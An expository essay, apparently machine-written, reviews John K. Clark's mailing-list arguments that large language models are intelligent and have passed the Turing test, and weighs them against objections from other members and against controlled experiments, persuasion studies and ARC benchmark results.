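# John K. Clark on large language models: his posts to the Everything List and Extropolis

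## John K. Clark and the two mailing lists

John K. Clark has long posted to internet mailing lists on philosophy and future technology. Since 2022 he has written often about large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. He holds that these systems are intelligent and have passed the Turing test, and that people will not stay in control of the far more capable systems he expects next. Many of his posts are a few lines about a news story with a link or a long quotation. He makes much of his argument in later replies, where he answers other members' objections point by point.

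### The lists

Clark's interest in machine intelligence is older than language models. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) remembers sharing a mailing list in the late 1990s with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The list was Extropians, the email forum of a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to overcome the limits on human life and intelligence. Its searchable archive, announced in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds about 256,000 messages.

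In July 1999 Yudkowsky posted his predicted dates for future technologies to the list, including nanotechnology in 2015 and AI beyond human level in 2020. Clark (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, thought the date for nanotechnology a little early. He added that nobody could tell which would come first, and that either would start the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or steer. An index of that December's messages, Extropians (1999), lists both Yudkowsky and Clark. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, forwarded a message Goertzel had written for another list, and by April 2001 Goertzel was posting to the Extropians himself. So Clark's "late 1990s" fits Yudkowsky but may be a year or two early for Goertzel.

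The Everything List dates from the same period. The computer engineer Wei Dai announced it on 15 January 1998 in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (Dai, 1998), inviting subscribers to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. He suggested some opening questions: what the set of all possible universes is, how probable it is that one lives in a given universe, and why people expect the future to be more random than the past. The suggested reading included papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. The two lists had ties from early on, and Dai (2002) sent one post, *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, to both. The Everything List's opening questions lead quickly to what counts as an observer and whether a computation could be one, so a thread about a chatbot has some connection to the list's subject.

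Extropolis is Clark's own list. By June 2022 he was advertising it in his email signature as "my new list", and he still called it new in January 2026. When an advertisement for duct cleaning got through in December 2025, he apologised and reminded members that the list has only two rules, the first of which is not to be boring.

Google Groups now hosts both lists. In January 2026 the Everything List held 5,812 conversations and Extropolis held 1,971. Clark had started 27 of the 30 most recent conversations on the Everything List and 23 of the 30 most recent on Extropolis, and 22 of those 23 appeared on both lists. Many were not about AI, since he also posts about Donald Trump, vaccines, chip factories and quantum physics. By early 2026 the Everything List was largely a place where Clark posted and a few others replied, so a post there may have drawn no objection only because nobody read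 it.

### How a language model is trained

Several of the disputes depend on what these systems are. A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, has 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor, according to the essayist Gwern in *scaling hypothesis*.

Training starts with a very large body of text, cut into tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then looks at the token that really comes next and computes a penalty. Over a text of $T$ tokens the average penalty is

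$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct token $x_t$ after seeing all the earlier ones. A confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The program works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that $L$ falls, nudges them all, and goes on to the next batch of text.

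Jesse Mazer quoted an example of the result on the Everything List. Researchers had asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence about the birth of the British politician John Prescott. It gave 58.10% to "Hull" and 3.08% to "Prest", the first fragment of Prestatyn, the Welsh town where Prescott was born. By the formula above, the loss would be about 3.5 if "Prest" were the correct continuation and about 0.5 if "Hull" were. Prescott studied in Hull and later represented it in Parliament, so Hull was a plausible guess. Mazer thought the network had probably been trained on the correct fact and had still given a higher probability to what sounded likely.

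A network at this stage has learned to continue text, not specifically to answer people. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers, on people's ratings of its output, and, in newer systems, on tasks whose results a program can check. Google's conversational model LaMDA is an early example. It gave the highest-scoring of its candidate replies. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* explains that Google also trained it on searches made by hired workers, so that it could query an outside search system before replying.

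### What Turing proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a game. A questioner communicates only by typed messages with a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is the woman while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most later writers simplify the game to telling a machine from a person.

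Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is a modest standard, since the machine only has to fool people three times in ten during a short conversation.

Turing considered the objection that a machine might talk well and feel nothing. He replied that nobody can check another person's inner life either, and that people get along by politely assuming that everyone thinks. He also proposed building such a machine by starting with something like a child's mind and educating it. In another text of about the same time, quoted in Roots of Progress' *What I've been reading, April 2023* (2023), he wrote that once machine thinking had started it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers",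 and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, a forecast close to Clark's own.

### LaMDA and the correspondents

The record of Clark's posts on language models runs from 12 June 2022 to 24 April 2026 and begins with Google's LaMDA. Google had suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed the model was sentient and had published a transcript of conversations with it. Clark (2022), in *WOW, it looks like the technological singularity is just about here!*, called the transcript mind-boggling and powerful evidence of sentience. Few specialists agreed. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Even Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose praise of the transcript Clark quoted, did not think LaMDA was sentient.

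Several people who argue with Clark in later years joined the thread that followed. Brent Meeker, a frequent respondent, judges a system's intelligence and feeling by what it does in the world. He pointed out that LaMDA acts only by producing sentences, whereas a Mars rover has to divide its attention and resources, and so has states that correspond to fear or satisfaction. Jason Resch, who is more sympathetic to Clark, picked out the passages where LaMDA described its inner life and recalled the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would one day join the debate over their own consciousness. Russell Standish, who enters in 2023, accepts that a singularity is coming but expects it much later than Clark does. Telmo Menezes, Terren Suydam and a member who signs as PGC also argue with Clark about AI.

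Mazer made the most detailed case against LaMDA's sentience. LaMDA's replies described enjoying time with "friends and family", which it did not have, and meditating every day. Mazer argued that it could not do this if it worked like GPT-3. Signals in GPT-3 pass once from input to output for each piece of text, without the loops found in brains, and the weights stay fixed after training. Nothing runs between messages. He also noted that GPT-3 had answered as a squirrel when prompted as though it were secretly one. He proposed steering LaMDA towards playing some other creature to see whether it keeps identifying itself as an AI.

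Clark replied that LaMDA's mind ran several million times faster than a human one, so the gap between two words of a conversation would feel like hours, "plenty of time for deep contemplation". This does not answer Mazer, because fast hardware gives a program no time to think if the program is not running. Clark's next reply was better. He argued that if a system without loops can talk this intelligently, loops must matter less than Mazer supposed. But that is a point about intelligence, and they had been arguing about whether anything in LaMDA was aware of itself. Clark often moves between the two questions.

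He also argued that human-level AI would be easier to build than most people think. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds and so carrying 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Clark said that would fit on a CD if compressed. Those instructions are enough to build a whole baby, so the part that specifies how a brain learns must be far smaller, yet it was enough for Einstein to go from knowing nothing in 1879 to general relativity in 1915.

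The arithmetic is right, and the conclusion is sound. It puts an upper limit on how long the instructions for building a learner need to be, but not on how much computation or experience the learner needs. The genome also works only inside a living cell that can already read it. Language models fit the argument fairly well. The program that trains one is short, while GPT-3's weights, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, more than 400 times Clark's figure for the genome, and their values come from the training text. Turing's proposal for a child machine relies on much the same idea.

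Mazer ended by offering an informal bet. He said that in the next ten or twenty years (by 2032 or 2042), neither LaMDA nor its descendants would persuade experts in general that they understood their own words as people do, or write novels or philosophy that critics ranked with the best human work. Clark replied that even if an AI cured cancer and found a quantum theory of gravity, some people would still deny that it was intelligent because its brain was not "wet and squishy".

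### The posts from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave Clark a system that anyone on the list could try. In January 2023 a member who signs as spudboy100, apparently the same Spudboy100 who had posted to the Extropians in 1999, told him that Goertzel disagreed about its abilities. Goertzel had written that systems such as ChatGPT and LaMDA were "barking up the wrong tree". Clark (2023), in *Does ChatGPT really have an IQ of 147?*, answered that anyone who said so was whistling past the graveyard, and added that Goertzel believed in ESP. Neither remark answers the objection, which was to the method and not to the idea of thinking machines. Goertzel (2001), in *RE: 2001 Foresight Gathering and theories of the mind*, had argued that a digital computer might equal or exceed human intelligence even if the brain turned out to use quantum effects.

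That April, Clark (2023) took part in a thread, *It's too late to stop GPT4 now*, about how fast AI would progress. In it, Standish put the singularity about 25 years away. He took Kurzweil's timetable and added five years because he thought Kurzweil had been off by that much. He was cautious because making a GPT-4 takes a society of hundreds of millions of people, and each person who contributes takes some 20 years to raise.

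From 2024 many of the posts pass on other people's essays and announcements:

- 6 March 2024: Clark (2024), in *My conversation with Claude-3*, posts his questions to a new model from the AI company Anthropic. Asked whether it believes GPT-4 to be conscious, the model replies that it has no personal belief on the matter. Clark says he got stock answers at first and slightly more interesting ones when he pressed.
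- 19 October 2024: Clark (2024), in *Machines Of Loving Grace by Dario Amodei*, sends both lists his own shortened version of a long essay by the head of Anthropic on what powerful AI could do.
- 2 November 2024: Clark (2024), in *Anthropic wants governments to regulate AI to avoid catastrophe 18 months*, brushes off another member's remarks about women's sports because a "huge cosmic upheaval" is 1,000 days away or less. The thousand days run out on 30 July 2027.
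- March 2025: Clark (2025) quotes a passage arguing that AI will eventually surpass people at every mental task, AI research included, and may then improve itself.
- About April 2025: Clark (2025), in *A new AI from Google can generalized knowledge*, reports that Google's Dreamer system has learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without anyone showing it how to play. The list member Cosmin Visan's whole reply is "AI! AI! AI!"
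- 11 June 2025: Clark (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, passes on an essay of that name, which declares that the takeoff has started. Meeker adds two words to the title: "So Far."
- 1 October 2025: Clark endorses Goertzel's rebuttal of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the same post Clark notes that Anthropic's newest model can work on a coding project for 30 hours, against 7 hours for the one released in May.
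- 23 April 2026: Clark (2026), in *Human extinction outlook*, writes to both lists and to ExI Chat, a third forum, about a graph in the journal *Nature*, and quotes a researcher who sees no sign in such graphs of a wall or plateau.

The April 2026 post also corrects an earlier date. *AI 2027* had put the singularity in late 2027, but Clark reported that the forecast had moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because progress had been slower than expected. He had earlier circulated a similar timetable in *The A.I. Futures Project*. It listed November 2027 for AI that beats the best human at everything that doesn't require a body, December 2028 for a cure for cancer and a self-sufficient robot economy, and December 2035 for self-replicating nanobots. In 1999 he had thought Yudkowsky's date of 2015 was a little early for nanotechnology.

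## Whether the Turing test has been passed, and whether passing it shows intelligence

### The argument from examples

Clark gave his fullest defence of the claim that language models are intelligent in June 2024, after PGC objected that nobody has a perfect test of intelligence, or even an agreed definition. Clark (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, granted this but said it had never stopped people from finding some acquaintances clever and others stupid, because they have seen examples of what each of them does. He argued that even dictionaries depend on examples, since they define words with other words. If a person had written what these systems write, he said, he and PGC would call that person quite intelligent. He concluded that the problem of intelligence "was solved about 18 months ago", which would be December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out.

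This is close to Turing's polite assumption about other minds, and a reasonable place to start. But how much an example proves depends on what the observer knows about whoever produced it. Someone who watches a stranger solve an equation can expect the stranger to solve similar ones, because people mostly learn algebra in the same way. Nobody had such knowledge about language models. Clark had also said that if a program solves a problem, its method is irrelevant. PGC answered with the example of a student who finds the exact problem in a library book and copies out the solution. This example shows that the method can matter, though how far language models resemble that student is a separate dispute.

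A week later, in *Claude 3.5 sonnet*, Clark (2024) explained why he thinks a machine can think. The only alternative he sees is vitalism, the idea that living things, and humans especially, have a "special secret sauce" that does not obey the physics of everything else. He had already made the same charge against François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC benchmark, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on new problems. By Clark's account, Chollet would not be impressed by a high score until he had checked how the program had trained. Clark called that condition a desperate attempt to save the last vestiges of vitalism.

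The charge of vitalism fits neither PGC nor Chollet. PGC had asked why someone who believes machines can think should expect this kind of machine to do so, and in the same post described a more advanced kind that might be general. Chollet was offering prize money to the first open-source developer whose program scored 85% on his benchmark, which a vitalist would have little reason to do. If vitalism is false, then some machine can think, but it doesn't follow that Claude can.

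### The genome argument

Clark also argues that a learning machine never needed a long program. He bases this on the size of the genome, 750 megabytes, as he did when writing about LaMDA in 2022. The idea predates his use of it. A forum comment, *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed*, defends Kurzweil's version but allows that an AI with a short program might still need 25 years to get through graduate school.

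In July 2024 Resch said he was surprised that better hardware had brought such progress without specific breakthroughs in algorithms. Clark said it had not surprised him, and cited the genome's 750 megabytes. Resch replied that a short starting program did not surprise him either. He was surprised that more neurons, more layers and more data had been enough to produce image generators, Go champions and chatbots. Researchers were still using a model of the neuron that he dated to the 1960s, and they still worked out which way to adjust each weight by backpropagation, which he dated to the 1970s. The genome argument does not explain why old algorithms work so much better at a larger scale.

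Resch's own explanation was that training had discovered new algorithms and left them in the networks in a form nobody can read. Clark thought this was basically correct. If it is, most of what makes a language model intelligent is in its weights, and the short program that trained them is little guide to that intelligence. Earlier, in *The code for AGI will be simple*, Clark (2022) had passed on a forecast that general AI would take only tens of thousands of lines of code. Menezes then made a related point, that a few lines of Python draw on decades of other programmers' work.

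Clark and Resch agreed that computers were already fast enough. Clark estimated that the brain has $7\times10^{14}$ synapses, each firing between 1 and 50 times a second, for a total of at most $3.5\times10^{16}$ firings a second. He compared this with the supercomputer Frontier, which does $1.1\times10^{18}$ calculations a second. Resch allowed for up to 1,000 firings a second per synapse, which makes the brain about as fast as Frontier. Both estimates rely on a guess that one firing is roughly equivalent to one calculation.

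In *Quantum Computing*, Clark (2024) copied a different objection from an exchange on Aaronson's blog. Aaronson argued that a limit on an algorithm's length puts no practical limit on how long it takes to find. The number of possible 750-megabyte files is $256^{750{,}000{,}000}$, which has about 1.8 billion digits, and nobody could search through them all in the lifetime of the universe. Clark replied that evolution had found a working algorithm in about 500 million years, so a vast number of them must work.

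That does not follow, because evolution keeps small improvements and builds on them instead of drawing whole genomes at random. A training program similarly makes small changes to weights to lower a penalty, and this kind of search can succeed even where good solutions are rare. This also weakens Aaronson's objection, because his number is the count of steps in a blind search, which no engineer would run. Clark's claim that engineers can hope to find what evolution found is easier to defend.

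Meeker objected to the figure of 500 million years, saying that evolution had taken 3.5 billion and that the first brains built on what single cells could already do. Clark answered that anyone who calls a single cell intelligent must also call a thermostat intelligent. Meeker does call it intelligent, writing that "Intelligence admits of degrees."

### Clark's dates and Kurzweil's

Clark has given slightly different dates for when a computer first passed the Turing test. On 8 April 2023 he wrote that a program had passed a month earlier, which suggests he meant GPT-4. In July 2024 he said computers had been able to pass for about 18 months, or since around January 2023, when the public had ChatGPT but not GPT-4. In May 2025 he titled a thread "Not only has AI passed the Turing Test it has blown past it!" On 26 April 2026 he wrote that a computer had clearly passed by 2023 and arguably earlier.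 None of these posts cites an experiment in which interrogators tried to tell a machine from a person. He seems to rely on his own impression of the systems.

He usually compares his date with Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which he called too conservative in April 2023. By July 2024 he had looked into what Kurzweil meant by passing, and reported that it required a computer to be much better than the best human at everything. No computer met that standard in 2023. Yet in April 2026 he again treated 2023 as the year the forecast was beaten, without mentioning Kurzweil's stricter definition.

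Clark's account of the stricter meaning also looks too strong. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms of the bet, three judges interview each candidate by text for two hours. That is much harder than a five-minute chat, but the computer still only has to pass for a person.

### The controlled tests

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have done the most to settle the matter by experiment. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they put a public version of the game online. An interrogator chatted by text for up to five minutes with either a person or a program, then judged which it was. Across 4,730 games, interrogators judged real people human 66% of the time. GPT-4 reached 49.7% with the best of many prompts. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that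 follows simple rules, scored 22%, and GPT-3.5 never scored above 20%.

The original ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5, so the system that was public when Clark thinks intelligence was "solved" did slightly worse than ELIZA. GPT-4 beat the 30% in Turing's forecast, but it fell well short of the human score, and *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 30% was not Turing's criterion for passing. The gap was slightly smaller in the later, randomised version that Jones and Bergen reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), where GPT-4 scored 54% and people scored 67%.

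The best evidence for Clark is an experiment that first appeared in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator chat with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and then choose the human. This is closer to Turing's game, and it is harder for the program because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 five-minute games. Some programs received only brief instructions. Others also received a persona to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the program over the person. Guessing would give 50%.

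| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with a persona passed the Turing test by any ordinary reading. Strictly speaking, though, the interrogators did notice a difference between it and the real people. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human three times in four because it fitted their idea of a person better.

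Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, 205 new participants and GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. Models passed at that length too, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, with 36 participants. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups, and the people sometimes took models for humans. Speech seems harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time.

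Clark is right that machines have passed the Turing test in text, but the experiments support a date of 2025 rather than the 2023 he gives.

### The persuasion study

In *Not only has AI passed the Turing Test*, from the May 2025 thread, Clark (2025) reported that GPT-4, when given a few facts about someone, is 64% better than a human at convincing that person that their conspiracy theory is wrong.

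The study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), covered 30 political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. It was not about conspiracy theories. The researchers had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, and randomly assigned their sides. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

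Compared with people who debated an uninformed human, those who debated an informed GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards. An odds ratio of 1.812 converts to a probability:

$$\frac{1.812}{1+1.812} \approx 0.644$$

Excluding ties, the informed GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, where an even match would give 50%. Clark's "64% better" is therefore wrong, though the news passage he pasted under his summary is correct. The effect was not statistically significant on the ten topics where opinions were strongest, which are presumably the closest to conspiracy beliefs. Clark may have confused this experiment with another, described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 21%.

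The role of the "few facts" is now doubtful too. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a calculation error, described in *Author Correction* (2026). With the error fixed, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). GPT-4 with the information still beats human debaters, but the study cannot show that the information was the reason.

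The bigger problem for Clark's title is that participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI about three-quarters of the time. The debates were not a proper Turing test, since the researchers had told participants that spotting an AI was not their goal. But because participants usually recognised the machine, the study is a strange choice of evidence that machines have blown past the test.

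Meeker suspected that people give way more easily to a machine, because losing an argument to a person leaves that person "one up". The data partly support him. Participants who believed that they were facing an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side, although a good argument may also have made them suspect an AI. When Salvi and colleagues controlled for this belief, the informed GPT-4 kept most of its advantage, so Meeker's suspicion may be true but does not explain most of the result.

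### A machine that is too clever

Clark answered Meeker that people could tell an AI from a human only because the AI was smarter, more knowledgeable and much quicker than any human. Meeker said this was not his impression. He found AIs talkative, polite, patient, repetitive and well organised.

The study's findings are closer to Meeker's view, though not on every point. According to its textual analysis, GPT-4's writing was more analytical and harder to read than people's, and used "I" and "you" less often. The researchers concluded that its style was easy to spot. GPT-4 was not talkative, because they had told it to write only a sentence or two at a time. By April 2026 Clark's own list of giveaways had grown to too smart, too fast, too knowledgeable and "too polite", the last of which had been on Meeker's list.

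If Clark is right that people recognise the machine because it is too clever, it has still failed the Turing test, which depends on whether they can tell it from a human. Turing expected this problem, and wrote in his 1950 paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid detection. The persona in the San Diego experiments served a similar purpose, and Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would. One interrogator correctly picked out the human because that partner did not know something "that any AI should know".

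Turing also accepted that a machine might think quite differently from a person and play the game badly. He proposed that passing the test would be enough to show thinking, and never said that every thinking machine must pass it. Clark could therefore concede that people recognise these systems as machines and still call them intelligent, but he can't count that recognition as part of a pass.

### Whether behaviour is enough

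In June 2024 Clark complained that nobody had a problem with AI benchmarks until computers began to pass them. That isn't true of the Turing test, which critics called too easy as early as 1964.

The best-known objection came from the philosopher John Searle in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions. The man follows the rules and passes back answers that read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules, so a convincing conversation does not prove that it understands. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, which might understand Chinese as a whole even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still would not understand Chinese.

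Clark's charge of vitalism leaves out at least one alternative, Searle's position. Searle was not a vitalist. He thought the brain was a machine, and that another machine could think if it had the same causal powers. Clark would probably call those powers the secret sauce under another name, and he would have a point, since Searle never said what they were.

Another philosopher, Ned Block, imagined in 1981 a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass the test by looking up each answer, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent. This is a good counterexample to Clark's rule that the method is irrelevant, but it doesn't describe a language model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}700}$ possible texts of a thousand tokens, and GPT-3 had only 350 gigabytes of weights. A model of that size cannot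 store a reply for each conversation, so it has to work from patterns that many conversations share.

The experiments give a more practical reason not to rely on the test. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the three-party games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation to explain their verdicts. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far simpler program that cannot do most of what GPT-4o can.

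## The dispute over memorisation, generality and new ideas

### The sceptics' case

It is hard to tell from a short conversation whether a model worked out an answer or memorised it. Several members of the Everything List cared more about this than about the Turing test. Menezes expressed the doubt in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when he wrote that language models "just predict the most likely text given a sample". Clark (2023), in *GPT4*, answered that GPT-4 could read a complicated diagram in a geometry textbook, which a mere language model could not do. Menezes granted this and called it amazing. But a network that accepts pictures as input can still produce its answer by predicting text.

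Goertzel had already said that ChatGPT was in the wrong forest and perhaps "on the wrong continent entirely". The passage Clark quoted gives Goertzel's expert opinion but no reasons for it.

PGC argued in June 2024 that someone with a big enough library, a good memory and an eye for patterns can produce solutions in a field they know nothing about, and that this works better the closer the problem is to something in the library. A student who copies a solution out of a book is doing the same thing. Another student understands the basics, tries several approaches and reasons towards an answer, perhaps one that nobody has found before. Their exam papers may look identical, and the difference appears only when the problem changes.

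PGC concluded that high scores prove little, because developers who know what a test contains can add similar material to the training data. He also concluded that language models are narrow AI, competent in set tasks, whereas general AI would cope with unfamiliar tasks of many kinds. His example was the self-driving car, which keeps encountering situations that its training did not cover. He said he would change his mind if there were overwhelming evidence that a system can independently formulate problems it has not trained on and learn to solve them, with notable originality, in unspecified environments.

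Suydam conceded more. He spent a couple of hours trying to get a new idea out of ChatGPT and could not tell whether his best result contained one, but he still called the response clearly intelligent. He suspected that human creativity is closer to what these models do than people like to think, though he expected no leaps like Einstein's without at least one more significant breakthrough. He also asked why a model that understands the world does not know when it is wrong.

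### What good prediction requires

Resch gave the best reply to Menezes' "just predict", and it is more careful than anything Clark wrote on the subject. He argued that predicting and compressing are the same skill. If a network gives probability $p$ to the token that really comes next, an ideal coding scheme can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A text of $T$ tokens then takes up

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = \frac{T\,L}{\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

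where $L$ is the average penalty that training lowers. Every fall in the penalty is therefore a gain in compression.

Resch then imagined the shortest program that prints every published book. If a book contains tables of planetary positions, the program can save space by storing the laws of motion and calculating the tables from them. He concluded that a perfect compression of all books up to 1904 would have to include Einstein's relativity.

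"Have to" is too strong. A law belongs in the shortest program only if it saves more space than it takes up. In 1904 few observations conflicted with Newton's physics, and storing them as exceptions might have taken less space than adding a law to explain them. Resch admitted that nobody could carry out the search for the shortest program in practice. Even in principle, nobody could ever confirm that the search had finished, because some programs never stop running and no general method can identify them all.

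Predicting text does not show that a network lacks a model of the world, because training pushes it to pick up regularities in the world that help it predict text. Whether a particular network has such a model has to be tested. Resch described an elaborate physical set-up to GPT-4, asked what would happen over the next hour, and reported that its answer was perfect. Clark (2023), in *The first time the authors of GPT-4 realize something unexpected*, passed on a similar case, in which researchers asked an early GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It arranged the eggs in three rows on the book and laid the laptop on top of them. GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied this answer, since the researchers had invented the puzzle, but both cases are hand-picked successes.

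Resch also had an answer for Suydam. He argued that we should expect a network to make confident mistakes, whatever it knows, because training rewards guessing. If it has to continue a sentence that gives Einstein's birthday as some day in March, it will score better by guessing "1" or "2" than by admitting ignorance. Clark wished he had thought of this argument himself.

Resch did see one real limit, the fixed number of layers that signals pass through. A network can therefore do only a limited amount of work on each token, like a person who gets ten seconds for any problem. He thought adding a loop and some memory would remove this limit.

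### Clark's replies

Clark's first answer to PGC was that a solved problem is solved, whatever the method. That is good enough for anyone who only wants the solution, but PGC wanted to know whether the system would solve the next problem, which depends heavily on the method.

His second, more substantial answer was that no problem is completely new, since every problem concerns matter and energy in spacetime. If an AI wrote a better sonnet than Shakespeare, he said, critics could still find something related in the training data and call the poem "mere memorization". This argument works against a critic whom no evidence could satisfy, but PGC had said what evidence would satisfy him. Although novelty comes in degrees, an unsolved conjecture is plainly newer than a reworded exam question.

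Clark told Suydam that even Newton stood on the shoulders of giants. Suydam replied that he had never claimed otherwise. He doubted that current models, starting from the same kind of inherited knowledge, could develop new ideas as Newton had. Clark did not address this doubt.

Clark and PGC meant different things by "narrow". Clark meant limited in the range of topics, and PGC meant unable to handle something unfamiliar. Clark listed subjects that Claude could discuss, from chemistry to French poetry and television sitcoms, and asked by what definition this was narrow. PGC referred him to Wikipedia, but a definition could not settle the matter. Clark's list counts against the idea that these systems perform only a few specific tasks, but a model might discuss any subject and still fail on problems unlike those in its training. Clark was also too hopeful about the near future. He thought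 that Claude 3.5 Opus, which was due later that year but which Anthropic never released, might be general AI or even superintelligence.

Clark complains most often that critics drop each benchmark once a machine passes it, and his favourite example is chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat any human at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Then computers won, and people decided that chess had never needed creativity. That was a fair response to a failed prediction, because the winning programs could only play chess, so Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires. Clark partly admitted this in the same exchange, in December 2025, when he said that a human grandmaster has a specialised chess program in his head and is not especially good at anything else. Meeker pointed out that the failure of several tests does not prove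 that no good test exists. Clark answered that he saw no evidence of a "secret sauce", but Meeker had not claimed that there was one.

### Chollet's puzzles and the missing breakthrough

Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC benchmark shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Clark reported that the average person was supposed to score 80%, but he doubted it. He was impressed that a program by Jack Cole had reached 34%, when nothing had scored above zero two years earlier. The program had 240 million weights and beat GPT-4, which Clark said had 1.76 trillion.

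The comparison supports Chollet's position more than Clark's. If a program 7,300 times smaller did better, GPT-4 lacked something that size alone had not provided.

Clark's stronger evidence was that a model had learned to translate Kalamang from several hundred pages of field linguists' reference material. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The reference material explained the grammar but did not contain the translations the model was asked to produce. Clark gave no score for those translations, but he was right that Chollet needed to explain them. This example addressed the objection itself. Clark had just said that Chollet was making excuses to preserve vitalism, which only questions Chollet's motive.

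In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC benchmark, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Clark said that the fundamental problem of general AI had been solved. When Chollet disagreed, Clark accused him of moving the goalposts, claiming that Chollet had promised to accept any score above 75%. This contradicts Clark's account from June, which said that no score would impress Chollet until he had examined the training. PGC objected that o3 had trained on the benchmark's public puzzles. Clark fairly replied that the organisers publish those puzzles for that purpose.

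Clark also predicted that people would find the second version of the ARC benchmark harder than computers did, but the first results strongly contradicted him. In April 2025 a standard version of o3 scored about 3%, while ordinary people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Those figures don't indicate how well the models of late 2026 perform, but they show that Chollet could still write puzzles that were easy for people and hard for the best machine of the day.

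o3 belonged to a new kind of model, which OpenAI had introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview. Its developers had trained it to write out long reasoning before it answers, and to favour reasoning that leads to correct results. The written steps act as the loop and memory that Resch had asked for, since the model can read its earlier work and continue from it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* concluded that no amount of extra computing would have got these results from GPT-4, and that further progress would depend on new ideas.

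This is probably the breakthrough that Suydam had said was necessary, and it arrived about three months after he said so. He was closer to the truth than Clark, who had treated the problem as solved since 2022. Goertzel's view holds up less well. Reasoning models are still language models that produce one token after another, so the approach he dismissed was at least roughly the right one.

### Proofs that no library contained

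A sceptic can always suspect that the answers to a benchmark leaked into the training data. Mathematics is the best available test of PGC's student because its unsolved problems are not open to that suspicion.

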